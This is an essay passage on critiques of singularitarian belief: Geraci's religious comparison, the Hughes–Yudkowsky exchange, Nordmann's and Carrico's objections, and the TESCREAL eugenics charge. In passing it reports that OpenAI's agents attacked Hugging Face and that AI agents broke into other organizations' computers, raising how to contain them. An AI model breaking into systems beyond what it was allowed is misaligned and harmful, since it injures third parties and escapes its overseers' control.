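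In his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the popular writings of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found several shared features, including dissatisfaction with the present world, the promise of a perfect one, and new bodies in which to live there. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new body was a computer running a copy of a person's mind. Geraci also thought that such promises helped AI researchers win prestige and support. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Müller cites Geraci and agrees that debates about superintelligence have "clear religious undertones".

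Some believers in the singularity welcome its resemblance to religion. The Mormon Transhumanist Association holds that the singularity parallels the Mormon Millennium and that technology may help fulfil prophecies of immortality. Its members are unusual among transhumanists. More than nine in ten transhumanists surveyed in 2007 expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention, and about two thirds were not religious.

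### Yudkowsky's reply

Hughes had posted an earlier version of his 2002 essay in January, and Yudkowsky answered its comments on the singularity one at a time.

| What Hughes wrote | How Yudkowsky answered |
|---|---|
| Extropians dismiss the dangers of new technology because they expect the singularity. | Yudkowsky believed in the singularity and had perhaps been the most worried person in the list's debate about runaway nanotechnology. |
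| The singularity is an abrupt break in social life, caused by several technologies together. | It is whatever follows from greater-than-human intelligence. Nanotechnology matters only if it helps to create that. |
| The idea comes from an old religious impulse. | The paper that Hughes cited mentions the singularity only in passing and gives no evidence for this. |
| Like the Second Coming, the singularity needs no collective action. | "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" |
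| It will raise up a technical elite and probably wipe out everyone else. | The institute's writings and the Singularitarian Principles call for everyone to benefit. |
| The best insurance is for each person to keep up with technology. | People rarely say this, and those who do soon find themselves on the margins. |

Yudkowsky mainly objected that Hughes had explained why people believed in the singularity without first showing that they were wrong. People told stories about winged angels long before the Wright brothers, but that was no reason to doubt that aeroplanes could fly. His answer about collective action is also good, since he and his colleagues were trying to change the outcome. But a small institute can work hard while everyone else waits for it to succeed, which is close to what Hughes later called messianic.

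Some of his other answers are weaker. An institute that wants everyone to benefit can still be wrong about who will. He also called the religious explanation unlikely because the idea first became popular among scientifically literate rationalists, but such people can have religious longings too. He objected to the word "apocalyptic", yet in 1998, when he gave his first loyalty to the singularity, he had called its final stage "the Techno-Rapture or Final Dawn". He had also said that nobody could avoid the singularity, which fits what Hughes wrote about inevitability.

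Hughes replied that he was making a sociological observation, not an insult, and that he wished he had paid more attention to Yudkowsky's work. Yudkowsky answered that if Hughes meant only the universal human hope for a better world, he should call it something else. On his own email list, Yudkowsky rejected any appeal to millennial tradition as harmful. Sandberg, who joined a week later, called the essay important but did not agree with its conclusions.

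By March, Hughes had changed the passage to say that, among millenarian movements, belief in the singularity was "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument" about measurable trends. He now attributed the idea's popularity partly to the appeal of apocalypse and redemption, whereas the January version had traced the idea itself to that appeal. The new claim is better because it separates the reasons for believing something from the reasons it spreads. Despite Yudkowsky's objections, he still said that the singularity needed no collective action and would probably wipe out most people.

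### What the origins of a belief can show

People often take an idea more seriously because many others believe it. This makes less sense when the idea might be popular even if it were false, for example because it promises immortality. Suppose someone thinks such an idea is 50% likely to be true, and that ideas of this kind become popular 80% of the time if they are true and 60% of the time if they are false. Learning that the idea is popular should then raise the probability only to about 57%. If such ideas spread equally well whether or not they were true, the probability should stay at 50%. The appeal of immortality makes popularity weaker evidence for the idea, but that appeal isn't evidence against the idea.

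Calling belief in the singularity religious can also bias how people judge it. Crossley (2024), in *Is Everything We Don’t Like “Apocalyptic?”*, calls it a cliché to treat millenarian movements as recurring, irrational threats to social order. Hughes did not think millennialism was always harmful, and he ended his 2012 paper by hoping for a version that would campaign for a basic income, shorter working weeks and anti-ageing treatment for everyone.

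A more useful test is whether believers let evidence, such as the passing of a predicted date, change their minds. In early 2002 a poll asked extropians when they expected the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity", and the average answer was 2017. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year. Someone could call the forecast a remarkable success or a complete failure, so the question was too vague to test anyone's beliefs. Yudkowsky owned T-shirts printed with "Singularity 2005", but he called this a target date rather than a prediction, so the year could pass without showing him wrong.

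On the other hand, Yudkowsky publicly abandoned his belief that greater intelligence would bring greater goodness. A faith can also abandon a doctrine, but he gave reasons that other people could examine.

AI progress up to 2026 makes it harder to explain belief in the singularity by religious longing alone. In 1998 people had to imagine machines that did AI research. Systems now complete a substantial part of it with little supervision, and people argue over measurements of how much this speeds up progress. Someone who has no interest in immortality could reasonably worry about an intelligence explosion, though the measurements do not show that one is coming.

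Other parts of the hope have gained much less support. According to Müller, Kurzweil expected people to be able to upload their minds by 2030. We learn almost nothing about whether a computer could preserve a dead person's mind by building a language model that writes good software. The old idea of the singularity combined several predictions, and success with one of them is only weak evidence for the rest.

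Grba is more dismissive and calls speculation about AI "utterly frivolous but not harmless". He argues that nobody has a precise definition of intelligence and that superintelligence would be a unique event, so forecasters have no earlier cases to compare it with. The lack of earlier cases is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including those that nothing will happen. The lack of a definition matters less, because people could see that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without defining intelligence.

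### Possible futures and present duties

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised a different objection in *If and Then*, a 2007 essay on the ethics of nanotechnology. He criticized arguments of the form "*if* a technology becomes possible, *then* people must deal with its consequences now," because they make a mere possibility start to look like a fact. Because people can think about only so many ethical problems, he worried that imagined futures would take attention from technologies that already existed.

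Suppose a scenario requires four things to happen, and each has a 50% chance if the ones before it have happened. The whole scenario has only about a 6% chance of happening, but a vivid description can make it feel almost certain. Arguments about superintelligence often depend on a chain of events like this, which is one reason it is useful that Chalmers states his premises separately.

In partial reply, Müller thinks that people who find the singularity unlikely should still discuss it, because they may be wrong and the impact would be very large. A 6% chance that everyone dies deserves some attention, but the same reasoning can justify almost anything if the imagined stakes are large enough. If saving humanity would allow 10^23 people to live, a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving it would be expected to save 100 billion lives, more than ten times the number of people alive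 today. If the chance were one in a quadrillion, the figure would fall to 100 million. Nobody can tell these chances apart, so the result depends mostly on a guess. Grba similarly objects to using expected values where people know very little about the probabilities.

Whether people have a duty to act now depends on when something might happen as well as how likely it is. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and countries may need it in eight, there is no time to wait for certainty. But nobody needs to design pensions now for people who may one day live to 1,000, because there will be time to do it once such people exist.

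Some of Nordmann's "ifs" have also come true. AI agents have already broken into other organizations' computers, so how to contain them is no longer a speculative question. His warning applies much better to plans for settling other galaxies.

### Whether such talk displaces politics

Carrico (2013) made the most extensive political criticism in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*. He argued that there is no such thing as "technology" in general, only particular tools that help some people and harm others. Anyone who says technology is accelerating therefore leaves out who pays for it, who owns it and who bears the risks. The word "enhancement" has the same problem. A drug that makes someone a better soldier may make them a worse friend, so people should ask what the enhancement is for and who decided it was good.

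Carrico thought that transhumanists had replaced ordinary political problems with promises that resembled the powers of God:

| Ordinary problem | Promise | Divine quality |
|---|---|---|
| Secure networks and usable software | Superintelligence | Knowing everything |
| Medical research and access to health care | Enhanced bodies and very long lives | Being able to do anything |
| Poverty and public welfare | Unlimited goods from nanotechnology | Perfect goodness |

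The comparison is ingenious but proves less than it seems to, since vaccines could fit the second row and artificial fertilizer the third, and both worked. It is more useful as a warning about what people may neglect. A government that expects a machine to cure every disease may see little reason to build clinics now.

Carrico's larger complaint was that talk of inevitable progress hides political choices. His example was automation, which was supposed to bring shared prosperity and more leisure. He thought it had instead helped concentrate wealth because workers lacked strong unions and governments lacked progressive taxes.

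*Cosmos-politanism* argues that transhumanism is itself "a highly ambitious body of political thought", so it can hardly be an escape from politics. Hughes is also a counterexample to Carrico's description, since he wanted democratic governments to regulate dangerous machines. A post on Carrico's own blog, *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009), quotes Hughes as saying that many transhumanists had begun to work seriously on regulation and security, and that this had weakened the movement's anti-government right. The post expresses sympathy with Hughes's personal position but little with his movement, which its title calls a "robot cult". Yudkowsky, who in 2002 called human politics "a temporary means to a transhuman end", fits Carrico's description better.

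But a political movement is not necessarily democratic. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, traces a line from early transhumanism to techno-utopian, authoritarian ideologies with growing connections to power. Grba gives the example of a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considered how to stop people from using future technologies to destroy civilization. One option was for everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, monitored by officers who could send in the police. Bostrom was describing what might work against an extreme danger, and people need to be able to discuss such remedies. But a reader who already believes that extinction is close may accept one too easily.

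Carrico was too confident that AI would fail. He wrote that people had no more reason to expect a superintelligent machine from steadily improving computer chips than from a pile of abacuses. Machines have since become far more capable than that comparison suggests, though they still fall short of superintelligence. But he was right that chips alone would not produce it. Companies chose to spend enormous sums on AI, and governments chose to let them. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, they showed that the pace of AI development still depended on people's decisions.

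Concern about superintelligence has also brought many people into politics. The Statement on Superintelligence asked for public agreement before anyone builds superintelligence, and other campaigners have drafted a treaty. But company heads and a few governments have made most of the decisions so far, which is much of what Carrico complained about.

### The connection with eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the most serious accusation. The name is an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, three related movements, and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share roots in twentieth-century British and American eugenics and that their ideas motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence.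 In their view, discriminatory attitudes remain common among the people involved, and talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps AI companies avoid responsibility for the harm they do now.

There is good evidence for some historical connection between transhumanism and eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", also led the British Eugenics Society. Grba mentions a racist email that Bostrom sent to the extropians' list in 1996. Bostrom apologized in 2023, but Grba complains that he did not withdraw his claim about race and intelligence.

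Transhumanists had answered earlier versions of this charge. In 2012 Hughes wrote that almost all of them defended reproductive freedom and considered selective breeding a foolish distraction from genetic treatments that could be available to everyone. He named the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane as a better ancestor because Haldane had rejected authoritarian eugenics and expected people to choose their own traits. Yudkowsky argued in 1999 that the Nazis had wanted to restore an imaginary pure race, while transhumanists wanted to create something new and offer it to everyone. That distinction does little to answer Gebru and Torres, since many British and American eugenicists also wanted to improve future generations.

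The difference between compulsion and choice matters more. A state that sterilizes people against their will does something far worse than a clinic that offers a treatment they can refuse. Carrico would reply that choice does not remove the problem, because someone still decides which abilities count as better, and others may feel pressure to conform. He made the same charge against conservatives who would forbid people from changing a supposedly normal body.

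Even if the history is right, it doesn't explain why companies are building general AI in 2026. They expect to make money from it, and governments expect military advantages, so neither needs to believe in human improvement. The same movements have produced some of the fiercest opponents of this work, including Yudkowsky, who wrote the Singularitarian Principles and has called for a worldwide ban.

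Grba adds that most people who study existential risks are white men from wealthy Western countries, and that they often dismiss proposals to stop or abandon a technology as impossible. People with similar lives can easily overlook the same options, though their backgrounds don't make them wrong. He also suspects that AI companies warn of extinction partly to look responsible and build support for licensing rules that would favour them. The pauses of 2026 make it harder to dismiss all such warnings as marketing, since the companies gave up some work and at least one release. But a company can sincerely fear its products and still profit from rules that keep out smaller rivals.

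Gebru and Torres also make a practical argument that does not depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays because its task is defined, but they cannot test a general system as thoroughly because nobody can list everything it might do. The evidence from 2026 partly supports this argument, because the successful automated repairs dealt only with failures that people already knew how to measure. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks. A medical company could still use AI to look for new drugs, for example, without anyone building a general system.
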